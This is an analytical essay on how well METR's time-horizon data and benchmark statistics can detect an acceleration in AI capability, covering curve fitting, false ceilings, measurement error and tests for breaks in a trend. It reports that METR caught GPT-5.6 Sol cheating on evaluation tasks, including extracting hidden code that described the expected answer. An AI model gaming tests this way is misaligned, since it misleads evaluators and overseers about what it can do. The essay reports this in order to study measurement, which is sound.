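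METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures model and says that this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Its author considers that much sensitivity unjustified and proposes a model with 8 parameters instead. An earlier note from METR gave almost the same range and added that there is little data on how superexponential future growth will be.

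Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures model, ran it on his own settings with a purely exponential horizon trend. With everything else the same, the model predicted that the automated coder would arrive five years later, in 2034. When he also fitted the slope to recent models only, using a doubling time of about four months, the predicted date was 2030, so most of the delay disappeared. He doubted that the other settings should stay fixed, because a different slope might change how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

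The main reason AI Futures Project gives for expecting doublings to get faster is theoretical. If some future AI outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The group acknowledges that this argument depends on how a very long horizon is defined, and its model lets users choose an exponential trend instead.

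Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a reason the trend could curve upward. An AI that notices and recovers from its mistakes can keep working on a task of any length, so beyond some level of skill, each doubling of task length becomes easier than the last. Redwood thinks this has already happened for software tasks whose results are easy to check, but that AIs still have trouble recognising their mistakes on many other kinds of task.

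How much error recovery extends the horizon depends on the errors that remain. Suppose an AI has a small, constant chance ε of making a fatal error per hour of human work a task requires. Its chance of finishing a t-hour task is e^(−εt), and its 50% horizon is 0.693/ε. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but the horizon stays finite unless the error rate falls to zero. If each halving takes equally long, growth remains exponential. Error recovery makes growth superexponential only if each halving takes less time than the last. Redwood's argument is a reason to expect that, but it doesn't include a rate.

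A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called superexponential trends "unphysical" and disputed that the trend must reach infinity in finite time for an AI to outperform humans on tasks of every length. The theoretical argument for such trends convincingly supports only the weaker claim that growth may well accelerate eventually. The forecast date depends on when the acceleration starts and how strong it is, and the argument establishes neither.

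In the December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo thought it plausible, but not likely, that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of a superexponential climb to infinity. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. The rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which he expected to slow, was another plausible cause. He also worried that METR might stop measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks are so expensive to build and time, and that nobody could then tell a steady exponential from a superexponential.

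### Four curves through METR's results

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss tested whether METR's results favour one shape of curve. The reanalysis uses item response theory, as the ECI does. In the model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes people, with a random amount added because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Moss estimated difficulties, abilities and the trend together, rather than in two steps as METR did, so the forecast reflects uncertainty about the tasks.

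He then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The linear one corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic one is superexponential, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating one is an S-curve with a ceiling. To compare them, he used a score for how well each predicts observations left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the predicted success rates were about equally accurate. Their forecasts were not so close:

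| Shape | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

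The linear and quadratic curves reach the one-month horizon 10 months apart and the 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Each interval holds only if its curve is right. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human task times as exact.

The power law and the saturating curve fitted the data about equally well. The power law bends upwards, but the saturating curve stops rising before the horizon reaches a month, so the upward bend is evidence against a slowdown only if we assume a power law.

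Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a range of dates the analyst considers plausible beforehand, which the data then shift or narrow. Here the date hardly moved from the prior, so any date published from this fit would have mostly reflected the analyst's starting assumption.

Errors in the level of the horizons affected the forecast less than the choice of curve. Moss calculated 80% horizons in two ways, once for a task of average difficulty for its length and once for a task picked at random. The second way gave horizons about a tenth as long, but delayed the 125-year date by only 20 months under the linear curve and 10 under the quadratic. Switching from the linear curve to the quadratic moved the date by 34 months. Thomas Kwa of METR questioned the tenfold gap because METR's own 80% horizon for the newest model lay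 between Moss's two values.

Kwa also objected that Moss had left out the models from before 2023. He guessed that the linear curve and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit the whole series best. Testing the curves on the longer series is sensible, because a bend is easier to see over a longer period.

When Moss added the early models, however, the four scores moved to within about 3 points of each other, with the linear curve narrowly last. None of the four smooth curves can follow the kink between the early and the newer data. Moss mentioned a line with a breakpoint as an alternative but did not fit one. Kwa's suggestion was worth testing, but adding the early models did not show which curve fits best. A forecaster who uses METR's horizons for dates beyond the next year or two should give the date under at least an exponential and a superexponential curve, and say which one they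 believe and why.

### Known ceilings and false ones

Sometimes the forecaster knows the ceiling before fitting a curve. A model can't pass more than 100% of the tasks in a benchmark, so K is 100 and the forecaster only has to estimate the growth rate and starting position. The logarithm of y/(100 − y) then follows a straight line, so fitting a line is enough to estimate both.

This makes the forecast much less sensitive to the newest score. With scores of 10%, 20% and 33%, a least-squares line on that scale reaches 90% about 3.9 intervals after the third result. If the third score is 39% instead, the line reaches 90% after about 3.0 intervals. When the ceiling was unknown, the same change in the third score moved the fitted ceiling from 57 to 400. But the known ceiling is a limit on test scores, not on the models' abilities. A score near 100% means that the benchmark has almost no tasks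 left that the models find hard. METR's time horizon and the ECI have no such maximum.

A ceiling of 100% is also correct only if every task can be passed. Some tasks have faulty instructions or tests that reject correct answers, so even a perfect model scores below 100%. METR gives the example of a benchmark where broken tasks cap scores at 98%. Every model's 99% time horizon would then be zero, however capable the model.

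SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, had a much larger problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that solved all 500 correctly would probably score about 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A model that has memorized the expected code might pass even a flawed test, so 84% is not a strict limit.

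A false ceiling like this can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose the odds of solving a sound problem start at even and double with each new model, while every model fails the flawed problems. The scores are 42%, 56%, 67%, 75% and 79%. On the logarithmic scale above, assuming a ceiling of 100% gives steps of 0.56, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.25, as if the rate of progress had more than halved. With the ceiling set at 84%, every step is 0.69. A forecaster who let the software estimate the ceiling would get 84%, but might mistake it for the limit of what the models can do. When scores flatten well below 100%, the forecaster should therefore inspect the problems that every model fails before fitting a ceiling.

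## How much of an apparent change in slope comes from the measurement?

The flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified can make steady progress look like a slowdown, and other measurement errors can make it look like an acceleration if they raise new models' scores more than old ones'. Such errors are common because the newest record-setter is the strongest model so far, and a test suite usually measures the strongest model least precisely.

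### The strongest model meets the fewest hard tasks

Testers learn most about a model's time horizon from tasks it has about a 50% chance of completing. In METR's success curve, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1, p is 50% on a 12-hour task, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. On a 15-minute task, p is 98% and p(1 − p) is 0.02. Testers would need about a dozen 15-minute tasks to learn as much as they learn from one 12-hour task.

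Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so METR has few of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 14 to 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the other 26. No task in the suite METR described in March takes longer than 30 hours.

The added tasks did help. On the old suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and on the new one it was 2.3 times. But stronger models soon used up the improvement:

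| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |
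| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The lower end stays about a factor of two below the estimate, because every model passes enough tasks to show it is at least that good. Only tasks that a model fails can limit the estimate from above. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to set an upper limit. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

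The upper end of the interval is lower for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean METR measured Mythos Preview better. METR gets these intervals by repeatedly redrawing tasks from the suite and refitting the curve. Since the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, any value above that depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR introduced its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements when it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

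Capability indexes have the same problem. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what Anthropic published about its use of the index, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update adds much longer tasks. These should raise the level at which measurements become unreliable, but the lengths of the new tasks are again estimates, which add their own errors.

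### How far can a few tasks move a horizon?

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. The best models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. A commenter on the post offers an approximation for suites whose task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If a model completes 70% of the tasks in such a suite, its horizon is close to the 70th percentile of task length.

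Fourteen tasks spread over two doublings of task length is seven per doubling, so each extra success lengthens the time horizon by about 10%, and two lengthen it by 22%. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, two lucky successes look like 37 days of progress. This can change the order of neighbouring models, but it barely affects a trend over several years.

A few tasks near the top of the suite can matter more. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, and METR traced almost all of this drop to a handful of machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks, and from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100% on three others. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised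 them. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the estimate.

Failures on easy tasks can also distort the result. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 counted as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edit improved its score. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve. The flatter curve crosses 50% further out, among long tasks that do little to constrain it.

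The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty on β², a common way to prevent extreme fits, and this made all the curves slightly too flat. The flatter curves lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which made the whole trend steeper. AIgazine reported the first published estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The correction lowered the estimate to 12 hours.

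Errors in the human times also push the newest horizons upwards. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because the suite has more short tasks than long ones, a task labelled as 24 hours is more likely to be a shorter task labelled too long than a longer one labelled too short. METR tried to remove this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths and extrapolating the resulting change in horizons back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 36%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

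The next table lists these results for Opus 4.6. The last column converts each difference from the 12-hour estimate into days of progress, assuming one doubling every 131 days.

| How METR measures Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Difference in days of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before the March correction | 14 hours 30 minutes | +36 |
| After the correction | 12 hours | 0 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 hours | −54 |
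| Same β for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes | −68 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | −85 |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | −97 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes | −153 |

The version with the same β for every model deserves some weight, because it predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than any other curve METR tried.

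Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. From Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 131 days predicts a horizon of about 7 hours 45 minutes. Several of the reasonable alternatives give estimates close to that. Most of them also change earlier models' horizons much less, so applying them to the whole series would not bring back the gap between Opus 4.6 and the trend. Measurement could therefore explain all of Opus 4.6's apparent lead over the trend since 2023, but it may not, since the 12-hour estimate and all the alternative estimates lie within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours.

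Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above trend at a 50% success rate but on trend or slightly below it at 80%, which also suggests that the high score depends partly on the fit. A curve that is too flat produces this pattern, because it raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

### Scoring rules and test conditions

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

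| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Counting cheating as success clearly overstates the model's ability, while counting it as failure may understate that ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

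METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as evidence that the trend has continued.

Changing the tasks can alter old results as well as new ones. When METR moved to its current suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

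Scores can also change with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and manages the information available to it as it works. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. A forecaster who compared the higher score with older models' standard scores would mistake a 37-point gain from the harness for progress between models.

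METR's own change of harness had smaller effects, but they show how fragile a slope ratio is when it rests on three models. METR ran the same tasks on its old system, Vivaria, and its new one, Inspect:

| Harness | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Slope ratio at Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 122 minutes | 289 minutes | About 10 |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 164 minutes | 270 minutes | About 2 |

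The slope ratio is the number of doublings per day from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 divided by the number from o3 to Sonnet 4.5. For the same models and tasks, this ratio is 10 with the Vivaria harness and 2 with Inspect. Some of the difference is chance, since a model doesn't pass the same tasks on every run. METR found that the choice of harness had a statistically significant effect for o3 but not for the two Claude models, and on the new tasks o3 scored almost the same with both harnesses.

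### Training for the tested skills

Developers can also raise a score by training on the kind of work a benchmark contains. *How to game the METR plot* notes that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public, and that most of those lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning. AI companies want their models to be good at both. The post does not accuse them of training for METR's chart, but training for ordinary commercial reasons would have the same effect.

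One of the time-horizon paper's lead authors accepts part of this criticism in a note for METR. He says developers can turn any automatically graded task into a training exercise. To build a test that doesn't overstate real-world performance at all, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' training exercises, which is hard. He adds that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

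Retesting old models does not reveal this problem, because the gain on the tested tasks is real, but other skills may not have improved as much. Suppose a new training method lengthens the horizon by an extra 50% on tested tasks but not on other kinds of work. The chart then shows a one-time jump of 0.58 doublings. If developers focus their training more on such tasks with each release, the chart shows a steeper slope.

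The obvious check is to test models on work that is hard to grade automatically, and METR's November update does some of this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show the current level of skill, but METR would need to give the same tasks to several generations of models to learn whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding. Infobae reports that METR also warns that the index behind its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration may overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

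### Two high scores may share one error

After one surprising result, forecasters often wait to see if the next model confirms it. A second high score adds less evidence if both results could be wrong for the same reason. If METR has overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, every model that passes them gets too high a time horizon. Successive models may also share a harness, a scoring rule and a training method.

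If the errors in two scores are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, the average of the scores is as precise as the average of 2/(1 + ρ) independent scores. With no correlation, this equals two independent scores, but with a correlation of 0.8 it equals only about 1.1, so the second score adds very little to the precision of the average.

Correlated errors make a false alarm from two high scores in a row much more likely. A single score comes out at least two standard errors too high about once in 44 times. If the errors are independent, two scores in a row both do so about once in 1,900 times. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, this happens about once in 100 times.

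Shared errors largely cancel when the forecaster compares the two new models with each other, but not when the forecaster compares both with an older trend. In its note, METR warns that a systematic mistake in its estimates of human times could have distorted the apparent acceleration in its own series in 2025, because most of the longer tasks lack measured times. A second high score is better evidence if it comes from different tasks, with measured human times, and from a different developer's model.

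### Why a lucky record stays in the series

A frontier series includes only models that set a record, so later results may never correct a lucky score. In the invented series from earlier, suppose the sixth model scored 169 by luck and its true level was 162.5, exactly on trend. Half a year later, the old trend has reached 169 and a seventh model scores 168.5. This is almost exactly on trend, but the series leaves it out because it isn't a record. Including it would have lowered the slope from 14.9 points a year to 13.8, closer to the true 13.

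Luck also inflates records when several developers compete. If two equally capable models have scores with independent errors of about 1 point, the better score is on average 0.6 points too high. With five such models, the best score is 1.2 points too high, and if the errors grow to 2 points, it is 2.3 points too high. A constant excess raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. But going from two models with 1-point errors to five with 2-point errors adds 1.8 points to the record even if the models are no more capable. Both changes are plausible at the frontier, where more companies now compete and the benchmark suites have fewer hard tasks left.

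METR's choice of models adds to this selection. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and one reason for leaving a model out was that it was far from the frontier at release. Leaving out such models saves effort and hardly affects a line fitted to records, but it also leaves fewer results that could show a record was too high. The most direct remedy is to retest the record-holder on new tasks, since luck on particular tasks does not carry over to others.

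### Does the bend survive a change of scale?

Even perfect measurements can show a bend on one scale and none on another. A suite might have ten tasks for each doubling of length up to one hour, and five for each doubling after that. If the best model solved the next five tasks in order of length every half-year, a chart of tasks solved would be a straight line. On a chart of time horizons, the horizon would double every year until it reached one hour, then every six months, which is a slope ratio of 2.

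Something similar happens with real models. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, and Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives overall success rates of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. On METR's original suite, their horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, respectively.

| Scale | o3 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
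| Overall success rate | 4 points | 5 points | 1.3 |
| Doublings of the horizon | 0.55 | 1.07 | 2.0 |
| Minutes of horizon | 44 | 151 | 3.6 |

The 1.3 is rough because the success rates are rounded to whole points. Still, the rate of progress in 2025 looks fairly steady when measured by success rates but appears to double when measured by horizons.

The commenter argues that capability has no natural scale that could settle which is right. An IQ of zero doesn't mean no intelligence, and a chess player with twice another's Elo rating is not twice as good. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, because the last few points might matter enormously or hardly at all. The commenter also doubts that an engineer who passed 75% of METR's tasks would be three times as good as one who passed 65%, though their time horizons might suggest it.

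The best reply is that an hour of human work means something outside the test. The commenter grants this, and calls time horizon perhaps the only measure of AI capability on which a doubling is meaningful. One of METR's authors adds that long tasks naturally break down into shorter ones, so it makes sense for task length to multiply as tasks get more complex. But he doesn't claim that doubling the horizon makes a model twice as useful, and he wouldn't be surprised if it sped up work on tasks much longer than the horizon by only about 1.2 times.

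The reply succeeds for forecasts about task length. Someone who wants to know when models will complete month-long software tasks should use the logarithm of the horizon, because the question is about hours of work. The reply does not support a general claim that AI is improving twice as fast as before. The ECI can't settle that claim either, because a slope ratio on that index depends on how far apart it places strong models from each other compared with weak ones, and that spacing comes from an assumed logistic curve. A forecaster who finds a bend should therefore plot the raw success rates too, and if the bend appears only in the horizons, describe it as faster growth in task length.

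## Which statistical tests can tell a real change in slope from chance?

A bend that remains after retesting and a change of scale may still be due to chance, because scores scatter around any trend. A statistical test estimates how often an unchanged trend would produce a bend at least as large as the one in the data. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, analysts conventionally call the bend significant. The right test depends mostly on how many results came after the suspected change and whether the forecaster chose the date of the change before looking at the scores.

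### A prediction interval for the next result

The simplest check is to fit the line to the earlier results only and see whether the new one falls within the range that the line allows. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the formula:

ŷ ± q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S)

Here ŷ is the line's prediction for the new date t₀, n is the number of earlier results, and t̄ and S are the average and spread of their dates, as before. The residual standard deviation s is the typical distance between a result and the line. You calculate it by adding up the squared residuals, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. The 1 under the root accounts for the new result's own scatter, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about the line. The multiplier q comes from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, so it is large when there are few results.

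For equally spaced results, a new one has to miss the line by the following amount to be surprising at the 5% level:

| Earlier results | q | Square root | Miss needed, in residual standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 1.83 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 1.45 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1.27 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 1.17 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 1.10 | 2.3 |

In the invented series, the first five scores have a residual standard deviation of 0.71, so the interval for the sixth runs from 159.2 to 165.8. The sixth model scored 169, well above that range. If the trend is unchanged, the probability of a miss that large is about 0.8%.

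That figure is reliable only if the formula's assumptions hold. According to Penn State's notes, the relationship must be a straight line, the errors must be independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the prediction interval depends strongly on the errors being normal. Penn State also limits the formula to values within the scope of the model, but a forecast always goes past the last date in the data.

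The assumption most likely to fail here is that errors are equally large for every result, because test suites tend to measure the strongest model least precisely. If the newest result has twice the scatter of eight earlier ones, the interval is too narrow, and a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one about 20% of the time.

Forecasters also tend to repeat the check at every release. Over ten releases, the chance of at least one false surprise is 40%, or 22% if they count only surprisingly high scores.

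Even when a surprise is genuine, the forecaster can't tell from it whether the level has jumped or the slope has changed. *Dummy variables and predictive tests* (Dufour, 1980) treats this kind of test as adding a separate term to the regression for each late observation. A term for the sixth model alone, a term for a permanent jump and a term for a steeper slope would each fit that model's score exactly.

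The next score helps distinguish a change in slope from a one-time jump, but only partly. If results are evenly spaced and the first new score is d above the old line, the next should be about d above it after a jump, or 2d above it if a new slope began at the last old result. When d is 3.1 standard deviations, which is barely significant with eight earlier results, scatter in the two new scores would still lead a forecaster to the wrong choice about one time in five, even if the old line were known perfectly.

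### The Chow test for a date fixed in advance

When there are several results on each side of a suspected change, the forecaster can fit a separate line to each side and compare their fit with that of a single line through all the results. The standard method comes from Chow (1960), *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, which treats the prediction interval as the special case of a single new observation.

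First fit one line to all n results and add up its squared residuals, giving SSE. Then split the data at the chosen date, fit a separate line to each part, and add up the squared residuals of each, SSE₁ and SSE₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would allow:

F = [(SSE − SSE₁ − SSE₂)/2] / [(SSE₁ + SSE₂)/(n − 4)]

The F statistic divides the improvement in fit per extra parameter by the scatter that remains around the two lines. If the trend has not changed, F is usually around 1.

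Suppose three more models follow the first five in the invented series. The table shows two possible sets of scores:

| Sixth to eighth scores | Slope before | Slope after | F | Probability if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 169, 183, 194 | 13 | 25 | 68.9 | 0.0008 |
| 169, 176, 182 | 13 | 13 | 28.6 | 0.004 |

The usual Chow test compares level and slope together, so it rejects an unchanged trend in both rows, even though the scores in the lower row jumped without a change in slope. A forecaster who cares about the slope should test the difference between the slopes alone. That difference is 12 points a year in the upper row, about nine times its standard error, and zero in the lower row.

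A high F in a Chow test doesn't confirm the date of a change. SAS's *Chow Tests*, a page of software documentation, simulates 100 observations of steady growth and adds 5 to every value from the 50th onwards, which raises the level but leaves the growth rate unchanged. The test gives an F of 101 at observation 50, 13 ten observations earlier and 26 ten observations later, all significant at far below the 1% level.

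SAS notes that the ordinary test does not apply when one side has fewer results than the line has parameters, which here means fewer than two. A predictive version of the test works with a single late result. Its F is the new result's prediction error divided by the standard error of that prediction error, then squared. Two late results fit their own line exactly, so at least three are needed to show any scatter around it.

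The Chow test makes the same assumptions about errors as the prediction interval. It also assumes that the break date was not chosen from the scores being tested, which forecasters violate more often than the other assumptions. A forecaster can fairly test for a break on the date a developer announced a change to its training method, but not on a date chosen because the chart turns upwards there.

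### Searching for the best date

When the date of a possible change is unknown, one can calculate F at every possible date and keep the largest value. Even if the trend never changed, random scatter will look like a break at some date, and this method picks that date. The largest F is therefore usually well above a typical one.

Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large that maximum tends to be. The resulting test, often called sup-F (from "supremum", a mathematical term for a maximum), uses the same search but a higher threshold. Andrews (2003), a corrigendum to that paper, gives more accurate thresholds. For a break in two parameters at the 5% level, the threshold is 5.97 when there is only one candidate date, 11.72 when the search covers the middle 70% of the data, and 12.80 when it covers the middle 90%.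 These values apply to a statistic that is about twice F. A forecaster who searched the middle 70% but used the one-date threshold would find far too many breaks, since even a threshold of 10.00 gives false alarms 10% of the time in that search.

The thresholds rise as the search gets closer to the ends because a line fitted to two or three results can take almost any slope. In the lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) warns that estimates and tests are misleading for breaks too near either end, and recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of dates. For a series of 14 results, the latest break allowed is after the 11th. This exclusion is statistically sensible, but it means the test can't detect a change that shows only in the last one or two results, which is the case that worries a forecaster on release day.

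The published thresholds are also meant for long series with explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time. Both conditions are a problem for AI trends. In a trend fit the explanatory variable is the date, which only goes up, so the thresholds are at best a rough guide.

Hansen's example shows how much a finite sample can matter. Hansen searched quarterly US GDP data from 1960 to 2011 for a break, with seven parameters, and got a statistic of 27. By Andrews's thresholds, a statistic that large had a 0.8% probability if nothing had changed. When Hansen simulated the search on data with no break, keeping the actual values of the explanatory variables, the probability rose to 10.6%. The GDP series has around 200 observations, while METR's has 14 record-setters.

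A forecaster can do the same for an AI trend by adding random scatter to the fitted straight line at the real release dates, searching for the best break, and repeating this a few thousand times. If more than 5% of the simulated series produce a maximum F as large as the real one, the bend is not significant. The simulated scatter needs to match the real scatter, including any correlation between neighbouring models.

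A test for a change in slope also has to compare the data with the right version of "no change". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures the share of variation between models on four benchmarks that a single common factor explains, recalculating it as each model is added. It reports a significant change in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004, based on comparing the real sequence with 10,000 random reorderings. The paper lists two limitations of this test: successive values share all but one of their data points, and shuffling the models cannot distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden change. Shuffling would be useless for a capability trend, because even perfectly steady progress looks nothing like a shuffled series.

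*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, tests for a break in the trend at every frontier model's release date that leaves at least three models on each side, and picks the date with the largest F-statistic. It finds a clear break in December 2025 in a measure it calls the compute multiplier. To estimate an interval for the doubling time after the break, it resamples the data and picks the break date again each time, so the interval includes uncertainty about the date. This is better than treating the chosen date as known, but the test for a break still needs a significance threshold that allows for the search over dates. Three models are also few for estimating a new rate.

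Break dates found by searching can be very uncertain. For the GDP data, Hansen's best estimate of the break date was the last quarter of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed to stay reliable for small breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to the end of the data in 2011. Hansen concluded that the break was weak or did not exist.

### A test for the last few results

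Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, gives a test for changes at the end of a series, which sup-F leaves out. The period of possible change can be as short as one observation, and the errors need not be normally distributed. The test compares the newest misses with earlier misses in the same series.

In outline, the forecaster fits the model to all the results and calculates a statistic from the last m residuals, where m is the number of results that might reflect the change. The forecaster then calculates the same statistic for every run of m consecutive earlier results, each time using a fit that leaves out part of that run. The p-value is the share of earlier runs whose statistic is at least as large as the one for the last m results. If 2 of 100 earlier runs meet that condition, the p-value is 2%.

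This approach is appealing because the data can be used to measure how often large misses occur. *Tests for an end-of-sample bubble in financial time series* (Astill, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) adapts the idea to detect explosive price growth that is still under way when the data end, which is close to what a forecaster of superexponential progress wants to know.

However, the test needs many earlier results. If there are n of them, a new result that is no different from the rest still has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the biggest miss. With 13 earlier results, that chance is 7%, so even the biggest miss can't be significant at the 5% level. Reaching that level takes at least 19 earlier results when testing one new result, and somewhat more when testing two.

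In the invented series, the sixth model's miss is more than six times as large as any residual in the original five-point fit. The probability that the newest of six errors would be the largest by chance is still 1 in 6, or 17%, if only their ranks are considered. The prediction interval gives 0.8% only because it assumes that errors are normal, and five scores are too few to check that. Forecasters who quote the 0.8% should state this assumption.

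The working-paper version of *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2002) also requires the series to behave in a statistically stable way when nothing has changed. A trend fit strains this condition because the test statistic weights residuals by the explanatory variables, and dates keep growing. A forecaster would do better to compare prediction errors divided by their standard errors. This doesn't help if measurement errors have grown at the frontier, because past misses then understate how large a miss can be by chance today.

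### Choosing a bent line by BIC

Many programs offer a different way to look for a breakpoint. They fit a straight line and a line with a kink, then choose whichever has the lower Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + k ln n

The first part rewards a close fit, and the second penalizes each of the k parameters. A kink adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope. The kinked line therefore scores better if SSE/SSE₁ is greater than n^(2/n), where SSE₁ now means the sum of squared residuals around the kinked line. The kink has to reduce the sum of squared residuals by 31% with 14 results, but only by 9% with 100.

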